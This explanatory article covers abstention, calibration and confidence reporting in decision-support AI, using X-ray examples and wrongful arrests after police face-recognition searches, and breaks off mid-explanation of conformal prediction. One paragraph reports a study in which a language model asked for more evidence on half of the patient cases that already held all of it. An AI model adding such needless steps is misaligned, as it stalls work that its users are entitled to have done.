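# Abstention and Confidence Reporting in Decision-Support AI for Safety-Critical Work

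## What does it mean for a decision-support system to state its confidence or abstain?

A decision-support system is software that uses information about a case to help a person decide what to do. A hospital may use one to estimate how likely each patient is to have pneumonia. Police forces use them to search photograph databases for a face, and military planners use them to pick out possible targets. The person who receives the output and makes or approves the decision is the *operator*. Most current systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to past cases with known outcomes (the training data) and then apply it to new cases.

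A decision-support model normally returns an answer for every input it can process, even when it has little basis for one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a drawback wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and surveys models that can decline to answer. Medicine has been slow to adopt such models. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) examined four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 and found that none could abstain. A more recent review, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, still finds that most systems return a label or a probability with no indication of how reliable it is.

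### Scores, rankings, recommendations and decisions

A hospital system that reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia could return a *score*, which is a number about one patient, such as a 30% probability of pneumonia. It could return a *ranking*, which orders the morning's patients so that the radiologist starts with those most likely to have pneumonia. When a search system such as face recognition returns a ranked list of possible matches, that list is called a *candidate list*. A *recommendation* names an action, such as starting antibiotics, which the operator can accept or reject. With a *decision*, the software acts without an operator, for example when it files an X-ray as normal and no radiologist ever opens it. The EU's AI Act similarly lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as outputs of an AI system, as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission guidelines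 on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

A score, a recommendation and a ranking leave different amounts of judgement to the operator. With a score of 30%, the operator still has to decide whether that is high enough to treat. A recommendation already includes that decision, because someone chose a *threshold*, the score at which the system changes what it does. For example, the system might recommend antibiotics above 40% and nothing below. A ranking shows which patients are at higher risk than others but not how high any patient's risk is, so the patient at the top of the list on a quiet morning may have a risk of only 10%.

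The distinction between a recommendation and a decision is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. If an operator approves every recommendation, the system is in effect making the decisions.

### Confidence scores, data-quality flags and abstentions

A *confidence score* is a number the system attaches to an output to indicate how likely that output is to be right. It is different from the risk score. If the X-ray system estimates a 4% risk of pneumonia, its output is "no pneumonia" and its confidence in that output is 96%. If it estimates a 60% risk, its output is "pneumonia" with 60% confidence. Confidence is therefore very high when the risk is very low, and lowest when the risk is near 50%. When there are more than two possible labels, *Classification with Reject Option* (2025)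 likewise takes the highest probability among them and compares it with a threshold.

A confidence figure is only useful if it matches how often the system is right. This match is called *calibration*. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the outputs given with 80% confidence turn out to be right. A system can be accurate but badly calibrated, for instance if it is right nine times in ten but always reports 99% confidence.

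A *data-quality flag* warns that some of the input is missing, stale, degraded or unlike the data the developers built the system on. For example, the patient may have moved during the X-ray, the blood result may be two days old, or the patient may be six years old when the training data contained only adults. The system may still display its answer next to the flag.

*Distribution shift* is the same kind of mismatch across a whole caseload. The cases a system receives in use differ from those its developers trained and tested it on. A new scanner might be enough to cause it. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on abstention, Rabanser (2025) warns that confidence estimates can become unreliable under shift, so a system that depends on them either abstains too often or answers when it should have abstained. The input therefore needs to be checked even when the confidence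 score is high.

*Abstention* means that the system gives no judgement on a case and tells the operator that it has given none. An empty field is not an abstention, because the operator may read it as "nothing found". *Deferral* is abstention that passes the case to a named person or process, such as the radiologist on duty. A ranked system, such as a triage queue, still has to put cases in some order when it abstains. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), it usually falls back on a default ranking or sends the case for manual review.

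### A thousand patients at two thresholds

Suppose the X-ray system reads images from 1,000 patients, and doctors later establish who had pneumonia. The system reports 95% confidence for 600 patients, 80% for 250 and 60% for 150. If it were perfectly calibrated, which no real system is, it would be wrong for 30 of the 600, 50 of the 250 and 60 of the 150. Answering every case would therefore produce 140 errors, an error rate of 14%.

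A system can abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Its *coverage* is the share of cases on which it gives a judgement. Its *selective risk* is the error rate on those cases, not a patient's risk of pneumonia.

| Confidence threshold | Patients judged | Coverage | Wrong judgements | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 140 | 14% |
| 70% | 850 | 85% | 80 | 9.4% |
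| 90% | 600 | 60% | 30 | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% nearly halves the selective risk. It also withholds another 250 judgements, 200 of which were right. The hospital avoids 50 of the system's errors, but somebody has to read 250 more X-rays. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well and how quickly that person reads them, which neither coverage nor selective risk measures.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives the formal definitions. In them, f(x) is the model's answer on case x, and g(x) is a selection function that equals 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of g over all cases, Φ = E[g(X)]. Selective risk is R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ, where Y is the truth and ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. At the 90% threshold, Φ is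 0.6 and the numerator is 30/1,000, or 0.03, so R = 0.05. Because a system can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting every case, as El-Yaniv and Wiener note, a selective risk means very little without its coverage.

The same trade-off appears in clinical work. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* describes a model that predicts whether people with a first episode of psychosis will go into remission, and that can also output "unsure". The paper compares four levels of caution, from using every prediction to using only the most certain ones. As caution increased, accuracy rose but fewer patients got a usable prediction.

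### Where the reject option comes from

The idea of abstaining goes back to machines that read print. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the recognition of worn and badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer weights the consequences of the machine's decisions and minimises the expected loss, or minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimal rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections. In a system for hand-printed forms at NIST, the US standards institute, rejected characters went to a human transcriber, an arrangement now called deferral, which made the automatic part more accurate but increased the amount of hand-keying. El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification"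 and studied the best achievable trade-off between coverage and risk, whereas most earlier work had added a reject mechanism to one particular kind of model.

### Noise in the case and gaps in knowledge

Confidence can be low for two different reasons, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give 50-50 odds both that a tossed coin will land heads and that *kichwa* means "head" rather than "tail". A dictionary would settle the meaning of *kichwa*, but nothing settles the coin toss in advance. Uncertainty about the word is *epistemic*, because it comes from a lack of knowledge, while uncertainty about the toss is *aleatoric*, because it comes from noise in the case itself.

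Collecting more data reduces the lack of knowledge but not the noise. Suppose some X-rays show a certain faint shadow, 40% of the patients who have it turn out to have pneumonia, and nothing in the image distinguishes them from the other 60%. With ten such patients in the training data, four of them ill, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 12% and 74% (a 95% confidence interval). With 1,000 such patients, 400 of them ill, the interval shrinks to between 37% and 43%. But the next patient with the shadow still has a 40% chance of pneumonia, so a system that answers "no pneumonia" will be wrong for about four in ten such patients, however many X-rays the developers add.

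A single probability does not distinguish chance from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that averaging over every possible bias of an unknown coin gives a one-half probability of heads, the same as for a coin known to be fair. To detect the lack of knowledge, one has to check how much the probability would change if the training data were slightly different. Kompa and colleagues did this for two heart patients by resampling a heart-disease dataset 1,000 times and fitting a new model to each sample. The patients' estimated risks were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation across the models was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. Kompa and colleagues would want more information about the second patient before a clinical decision.

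"More data" here means more cases of the same kind, with the same measurements. A new measurement can remove what looked like noise. For example, a CT scan might distinguish patients whose X-rays look alike. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make this point in general terms, and add that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so some of the uncertainty removed as noise returns as lack of knowledge.

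*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data of the same kind sometimes does not reduce a system's lack of knowledge. In Young's construction, all the training cases come from one group, whose outcomes are coin flips, but the system is asked about a second group, whose outcomes all depend on a single hidden fact. One case from the second group would reveal that fact, which no number of cases from the first group can do. Similarly, training a system on more adult X-rays may never improve its reading of infant X-rays.

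Sometimes no more data can be collected. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* describes radiologists who had a model for thymic tumours, a rare disease, built on more than ten years of scans. Given that the dataset could not grow, they wanted to know how far to trust the model for one new patient.

The rough distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful to an operator because it prompts them to ask what further information would help with this patient, and whether anyone can get it. Some researchers would drop the distinction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that it is too coarse and has caused confusion, which seems fair as a complaint about theory.

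### "Low risk" is not "cannot tell"

A low score is a judgement that the patient probably doesn't have pneumonia. If the X-ray system reports a 4% risk from a sharp image, the doctor can reasonably look for another cause of the cough. But if the image is so underexposed that half of each lung is black, a system that has to return a number may well also return 4%, since no sign of pneumonia is visible. The X-ray should be repeated, but a doctor who sees only "4%" has no reason to order another. Returning 50% would be no better, because that is also the correct score for a patient who has an even chance of having pneumonia.

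Formal treatments therefore keep abstention separate from the scale. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) adds an abstention symbol, ⊥, to the set of ordinary answers and uses different mechanisms to determine what to predict and whether to predict.

The reason for an abstention also matters. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, where the model cannot recover the relation between the input and the answer (as with the faint shadow), from *novelty rejection*, where the case differs too much from the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. A second X-ray might be enough for the patient whose first image was underexposed, but it would not help the patient with the faint shadow.

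Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, object that plain abstention does not distinguish cases where one more piece of information might be enough from cases that a clinician should take over. They gave three language models 200 descriptions of synthetic patients, made by presenting each of 50 cases with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence. Each model could diagnose, ask for one more item of evidence, or defer to a clinician. The models did not all make the same choice on 137 of the 200 descriptions. One model, Qwen, asked for more evidence on 25 of the 50 descriptions that already included all of it. Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two options, diagnose or abstain. Compared with this setup, having three options prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones.

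## Why can a system that always returns a ranking mislead its users?

A system that always returns a ranking puts something first even when the right answer is missing. The first item is then only the closest of the wrong answers, and the operator cannot tell this from its position. Ranked lists of military targets have the same weakness, but the best-documented harm comes from police face recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) reports 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed an incorrect result. The organisation filed it on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested in 2024.

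### How a search produces a candidate list

Clare Garvie's 2023 guide for defence lawyers, published in the magazine of the US association NACDL, divides a face recognition search into five steps. An officer picks a photograph of the unknown person, called the *probe image*, and then a database, often of mugshots or driving licences. Many systems then let the officer edit the probe. Some edits are minor, such as cropping, but officers have also pasted another person's open eyes over a suspect's closed ones. The software then runs the search, and an officer reviews the candidates.

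In the fourth step, the software finds the face in the probe image, usually rotates and resizes it to a standard position, and passes it through a neural network. The network outputs a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on pairs of photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, they adjust it to give a higher similarity score when a pair shows one person and a lower score when it shows two. The network can then compare faces that were never in its training data.

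A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the probe's vector were (0.8, 0.6). The database holds three people: Adams (0.6, 0.8), Baker (1, 0) and Clark (0, 1). Because these vectors all have length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. Adams scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, Baker scores 0.80 and Clark scores 0.60, so the candidate list is Adams, Baker, Clark.

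Now suppose the person in the probe image is Davis, who has no photograph in the database. The list still reads Adams, Baker, Clark, with the same scores, because the system only compares the probe with people in the database. If the system had a threshold and returned only candidates scoring above 0.98, the search would return no one.

According to Garvie, the candidate list from a real search can contain anything from no photographs to hundreds, depending on the system's configuration and the quality of the probe. If a list shows twenty different people, at least nineteen are wrong, even when the search has succeeded.

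### Ten false candidates from ten million photographs

A threshold does not solve the problem if the database is large. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. If a police force sets its threshold to give a false match rate of one in a million and searches 10 million photographs, each of a different person, the expected number of false candidates is 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

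Suppose also that 90% of comparisons between two photographs of the same person score above the threshold. If the culprit is in the database every time, an average search returns 0.9 correct candidates and 10 false ones, so about 8% of all candidates are correct. If the culprit is in the database only half the time, the average falls to 0.45 correct candidates, and about 4% of all candidates are correct. The comparison is very accurate, but most candidates are wrong because the search makes 10 million comparisons, of which at most one can be a true match.

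The number of false candidates depends on both the threshold and the size of the database:

| Photographs searched | False match rate | Expected false candidates | Chance that a search for an absent person comes back empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 90% |

The last column treats comparisons as independent, but real comparisons are not. Some faces have many lookalikes, and Garvie notes that many algorithms give higher scores to wrong candidates who share the suspect's race, sex and age. Real databases can also be larger than the one in the example. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs a search system called FACES for police across the state. It held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to Dillon's complaint. A false match rate of one in a million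 would produce about 38 false candidates from that many images, though some would be images of the same person. But a larger database is also more likely to contain the culprit.

### What a "93% match" measures

The similarity score does not measure how likely the candidate is to be the right person, although police and vendors often call it a "confidence score". Vendors choose the scale, such as a percentage or a number from 0 to 1,000. In the example above, a vendor could display Adams's 0.96 as "96%", even though the person in the probe was Davis.

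Converting the score to a probability requires knowing how often photographs of the same person score that high, how often photographs of different people do, and how likely the candidate was to be the right person before the search. The third quantity varies greatly. At a passport gate, the software makes one comparison, and the traveller is nearly always the passport's owner, so a score above the one-in-a-million threshold leaves almost no doubt. In the search of 10 million photographs, a candidate above the same threshold has at best about an 8% chance of being the right person.

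The percentage is easy to misread. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reported that the software had concluded "with 93 percent confidence" that Dillon was the suspect. Garvie's guide, which criticizes the technology, repeats a comparison between a 75% match and an eyewitness who is 75% sure.

False matches can also receive very high scores. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system alerts guards when a visitor resembles someone on its list. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, a former guard has sworn that up to a dozen false alerts a day showed 100% similarity, some of them for people who looked nothing alike. The guard thought that up to half of all alerts were false, but the casino's security director testified that about 10% were. The court has not settled which figure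 is right.

### Dillon, Lipps and Osorio

In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, wrote in his notes that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had run a facial recognition search and found "a 93% match on facial features". O'Connell repeated the phrase in the application for an arrest warrant. Nine months after the incident, a deputy arrested a man named Dillon at home in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October 2024, after Dillon's lawyer gave them evidence that Dillon had been at work on the day of the incident, Reason reported.

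Most of what is known about the search comes from Dillon's allegations. He alleges that the probe images were phone photographs of a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance video, with the man's face turned and partly in shadow. He also alleges that the sergeant did not check whether the images were good enough, and did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates there were or how they had scored. The original complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), linked the search to FACES and named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. The amended complaint dropped the sheriff and referred only to an unnamed database, so it is unclear which software produced the 93% figure or on what scale.

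Dillon also alleges that O'Connell left out of the warrant application all the evidence that he was not the suspect. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer. Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date. Dillon had told O'Connell by telephone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

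Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* reports that prosecutors dismissed the charges after her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and that she left jail on Christmas Eve 2025. The neighbouring West Fargo police held the licence for the facial recognition software, which came from Clearview AI. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she alleges in her suit against the city and Detective Lucas Heck that she did not look like the woman in the surveillance video, that no witness from the banks had identified her, and that Heck sought a warrant without corroborating the search result.

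The case of Alain Vizcay Osorio has gone furthest in court. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspect cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, where a camera recorded his unobstructed face. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still through face recognition, which linked it to a mugshot of Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of the ruling in the Argentine legal publication Diario Judicial, reports that police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and held him for about two weeks. A grand jury indicted him in March, but prosecutors dropped the case in May because he had shown that he was working in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

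Osorio sued, and in November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the case proceed. Meredith wrote that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to a Reuters report quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He compared unquestioning trust in the software to trust in a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, though he accepted that the software is probably more reliable. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they broke clearly established law.

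The ruling does not establish that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's facts are true, and Meredith noted that Kilmer could still receive immunity based on later evidence. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

The ruling also doesn't cover a search result that a witness has apparently confirmed. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face recognition search and a photo lineup in which the victim picked her out. Ed White of the Associated Press reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a judge dismissed her suit in 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal minimum for an arrest. Dillon's case is more like Woodruff's than Osorio's in this respect, because the restaurant manager picked him from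 a lineup and wrote that she was "100%" sure.

### Does the list influence the person who checks it?

Police forces rely on a human reviewer to discard false candidates, but the order of the list can affect the reviewer's judgement. In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 computer-generated candidate lists as part of their normal casework, and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to falsely identify a print near the top of the list, sometimes when the matching print was further down.

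Users have reason to pay attention to rank, because the first candidate is usually the best choice when the right person is in the database and the image is good. The habit becomes dangerous when the person is absent, because the system displays the first candidate just as prominently and that candidate is always wrong.

Labels have a similar effect on how people judge faces. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some volunteers also saw an earlier decision that the faces did or did not match, which they believed came from a computer or from another person. The label moved their ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever source they thought it had. It changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match, but they were no worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching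 ones. The volunteers were not trained examiners and judged single pairs, so the size of the effect in a police department could be quite different.

Reviewers also make many mistakes without any misleading label. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Training and selection therefore seem to help, while practice alone does not.

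The candidate list shapes a photo lineup even though the witness, unlike the reviewer, has never seen it. The software selected the candidate for looking like the culprit, and police then choose the other photographs, called fillers, for looking like the candidate. An innocent lookalike will therefore usually resemble the culprit more than any of the fillers do. A witness who picks the lookalike repeats the software's error, but the identification appears in the case file as a second piece of evidence. The ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024) records that Detroit's police chief acknowledged this risk after the Woodruff case. The city's police no longer make arrests based on such lineups.

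### "An investigative lead only"

Agencies and vendors reply that a candidate list is only a lead, so the error lies with the officer who treats it as an identification. The Pinellas sheriff's office gave the fullest version of this defence when Dillon sued, stating that its results "are never 'matches'" and that liability for a wrongful arrest rests solely with the officer who made the decision. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* quotes the office calling the failure "a people problem". The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said that if anyone offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. Dillon's lawyer, Nathan Freed Wessler, also told CBS News that the technology produces possible leads and cannot produce matches.

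The three cases support much of this defence. Work records cleared Dillon and Osorio, and bank records cleared Lipps. Police could have looked for such records before the arrests. Judging by the images in the court file, the men in Osorio's case also had different head shapes, haircuts and complexions, so a careful look at two photographs might have been enough to clear him. An officer who would arrest someone on this evidence might also arrest someone on an anonymous tip.

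The defence is weaker as a guide to preventing further cases, because the warnings were already in place. Jacksonville Beach had a written order that results were "strictly investigative leads", and Florence's policy ruled out treating a result as probable cause without further investigation. Lipps alleges that West Fargo and the state of North Dakota both had policies against relying on a result alone. According to the ACLU, a Louisiana sheriff's office had signed a contract with Clearview AI acknowledging that officers must verify results. One of its detectives still obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man who had never been to Louisiana, and Reid spent six days in jail.

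Such warnings may sometimes work. Wrongful arrests become public, but nobody counts the times an officer read the warning, checked and dropped the lead. New York's police made 2,878 arrests following face recognition searches in the first five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and nobody knows how many were mistaken. The known cases show that a warning is not a reliable safeguard, but they are not enough to calculate an error rate.

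The instruction to investigate further is also vague. Dillon's lawyers argue that the Jacksonville Beach order told officers to determine identity themselves but didn't specify what evidence would count, so an officer could think a lineup was enough. In another case, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office cited a lineup to defend its arrest of Jalil Richardson, who was at work in North Carolina when the vehicle in question was stolen. In a statement to reporters, which Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reproduces in part, the office called face recognition one tool among many and said the victim had picked Richardson from a lineup.

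A warning can also fail to reach the people who make the decision. If Dillon's account is right, O'Connell never saw a candidate list, only an email from another agency that gave one name and one percentage, without the other candidates or any caveat. The judge who signed the warrant then saw the same percentage. In Reid's case, the judge did not even learn that police had used face recognition, because the detective attributed the identification to "a credible source", according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. Osorio alleges that Kilmer similarly wrote of "investigative tools". The Pinellas office is right that a candidate list is not an identification, but the people who made the decisions in these cases did not see a list.

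### Searches that can return nobody

NIST evaluates face recognition search algorithms both with and without a score threshold. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 2* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka call searching without a threshold "investigation". The system returns a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores, and a person reviews them. The evaluators search for people who are in the database and count how often the right person fails to appear at or near the top of the list. This measure excludes searches for people who aren't in the database, so an algorithm can do well on it even though every such search returns only false candidates.

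In "identification", the version with a threshold, the evaluators set the threshold so that only a small share of searches for people who are not in the database return any candidates. They then count how often the system misses people who are in the database. An algorithm misses at least as many people with the threshold as without it, because the right candidate has to clear the threshold as well as rank highly.

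Letting a search come back empty means losing some correct leads. Suppose police run 1,000 searches of the 10 million photographs, and the culprit is in the database in 500 of them. With a false match rate of one in a million and a 90% chance of finding a culprit who is there, the searches return 450 culprits and about 10,000 false candidates. If a stricter threshold cuts the false match rate to one in 100 million and the chance of finding the culprit to 70%, the searches return 350 culprits and only about 100 false candidates. Police lose 100 correct leads, which matters a great deal if the crimes are serious and there is no other evidence. The loss would probably be larger with grainy surveillance images, since two photographs of the same person would score lower.

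A police force might therefore reasonably keep the longer list for a murder or a missing child, provided trained examiners review it and nobody reduces it to a name and a percentage. Ten innocent candidates per search are harder to justify in a shoplifting case.

An empty list can also mislead. It may mean that the person is not in the database or that the probe image was too poor to match anyone, and an officer who assumes the first may wrongly rule out a suspect. Checking the image before the search would distinguish these cases, but Garvie found no national US minimum standard for photo quality. Such a check might have stopped the search for Dillon, if the images were as bad as he alleges, but not the search that led to Osorio, because that image was clear.

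Some wrongful arrests follow a correct match. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a case in Jacksonville in which an officer posing as a child online received photographs from a man trying to arrange a meeting. Police ran the photographs through face recognition and arrested a supermarket assistant manager, whom the article calls Nick. The photographs did show Nick, but an impersonator had taken them from the internet. A stricter threshold would not have helped him, because the software had matched the photographs correctly and police still had to find out who had sent them.

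## Where do confidence scores come from, and when are they wrong?

A chatbot can state its confidence in words, but most classifiers calculate a number from the same raw outputs that determine their answer. Developers train these systems mainly to answer correctly, so the confidence score can be far off even when the answers are good.

### From raw outputs to probabilities

The last layer of a neural network usually produces one number for each possible label, called a *logit*, which can be positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

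p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for label k. Suppose the X-ray system produces a logit of 4 for "no pneumonia" and 1 for "pneumonia". Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ is about 2.7, the probability of "no pneumonia" is 54.6/57.3, or about 95%. This calculation doesn't take into account how often the system is right. It would also produce probabilities for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" if the input were a photograph of a cat.

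The usual training method also pushes the probabilities up. Developers adjust the network to minimise the *negative log-likelihood*, which is the average of −log(p) over the training cases, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A correct label given a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.105, and one given 99% has a loss of 0.010. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a large network eventually labels almost every training case correctly, and can then reduce the loss further only by moving its probabilities closer to 100%. The network is then just as confident on new cases, where it makes more mistakes. In one of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on those images rose because the probabilities became less accurate.

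Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, although they could not establish the cause. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, an old five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was much too high.

### How to calculate calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. An evaluator sorts the test cases into bins by confidence, measures the gap in each bin, and weights it by the share of cases in that bin:

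ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

In this formula, |B_m| is the number of cases in bin m, n is the total number of cases, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is the average confidence in the bin. Suppose a hospital tests an overconfident version of the X-ray system on 1,000 patients:

| Confidence | Patients | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share of patients × gap |
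|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 528 | 88% | 7 points | 4.2 points |
| 80% | 250 | 175 | 70% | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 60% | 150 | 84 | 56% | 4 points | 0.6 points |

The ECE is 4.2 + 2.5 + 0.6 = 7.3 percentage points. The largest gap is 10 points, and Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at this maximum when the stakes are high.

A low ECE can hide errors that cancel out within a bin. If a system reports 90% confidence for equal numbers of adults and children, and is right for 99% of the adults and 81% of the children, the bin is 90% accurate overall and the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero.

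### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* corrects the probabilities after training by dividing every logit by the same number, T. Developers run the finished network on held-out cases with known answers and choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. The largest logit stays the largest, so the system's answers do not change.

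For the 1,000 patients above, the best T is about 1.5. Logits of 4 and 1 become 2.67 and 0.67, which lowers the confidence from 95% to 88%. A confidence of 80% becomes 72%, and 60% becomes 57%. The ECE falls from 7.3 points to about 0.7, but a proper test would use patients who weren't used to choose T.

Temperature scaling had a similarly large effect on real networks. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. It did at least as well as more complicated methods on most of their image tasks. One of those methods, which fits thousands of parameters to the held-out cases, raised the same network's ECE to 25.5%.

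Scaling changes how many patients the system judges at a given threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the original X-ray system judges 600 patients and is wrong about 72 of them, a selective risk of 12%. After scaling, its highest confidence is 88%, so it abstains on everyone. This tells the hospital that it can't expect 90% accuracy in any of the three groups. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 85%, the system judges the same 600 patients and makes the same 72 errors.

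### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of models that do the same task and whose probabilities are averaged. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends about five neural networks. Each network learns from all the training data but starts from different random settings and receives the data in a different random order.

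The networks tend to give similar scores on cases like those in the training data, and may give different scores on others. Suppose five networks give an adult's X-ray probabilities of 96%, 94%, 95%, 97% and 93% for "no pneumonia", which average 95%. For an infant's X-ray they give 97%, 35%, 88%, 52% and 78%, which average 70%. The first network alone would have given the two patients nearly the same score, 96% and 97%.

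Disagreement between models is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Kompa and colleagues measured this uncertainty by fitting models to resampled data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their neural networks perform worse, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training cases. Starting each network from different random weights produced enough variety between networks without discarding data.

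Averaging the outputs of several networks also makes the answers more accurate. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Five networks need about five times as much computation as one, which may matter for a drone but probably not for a hospital reading a few hundred X-rays a day.

An ensemble can still be confidently wrong about something unfamiliar. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters, adding more networks raised the ensemble's uncertainty. But the networks agreed most on the letter I, because it looks like a 1. An ensemble might also agree on "pneumonia" for a rare lung disease that looks like pneumonia on an X-ray.

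### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer chooses how often the set may miss the right answer, and the method makes the sets large enough to stay within that limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, *split conformal prediction*, which works with any trained model.

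Suppose a system chooses between four diagnoses: pneumonia, heart failure, collapsed lung and normal. The developer allows a 10% error rate and sets aside 99 patients who were not in the training data and whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each of the 99 patients, calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
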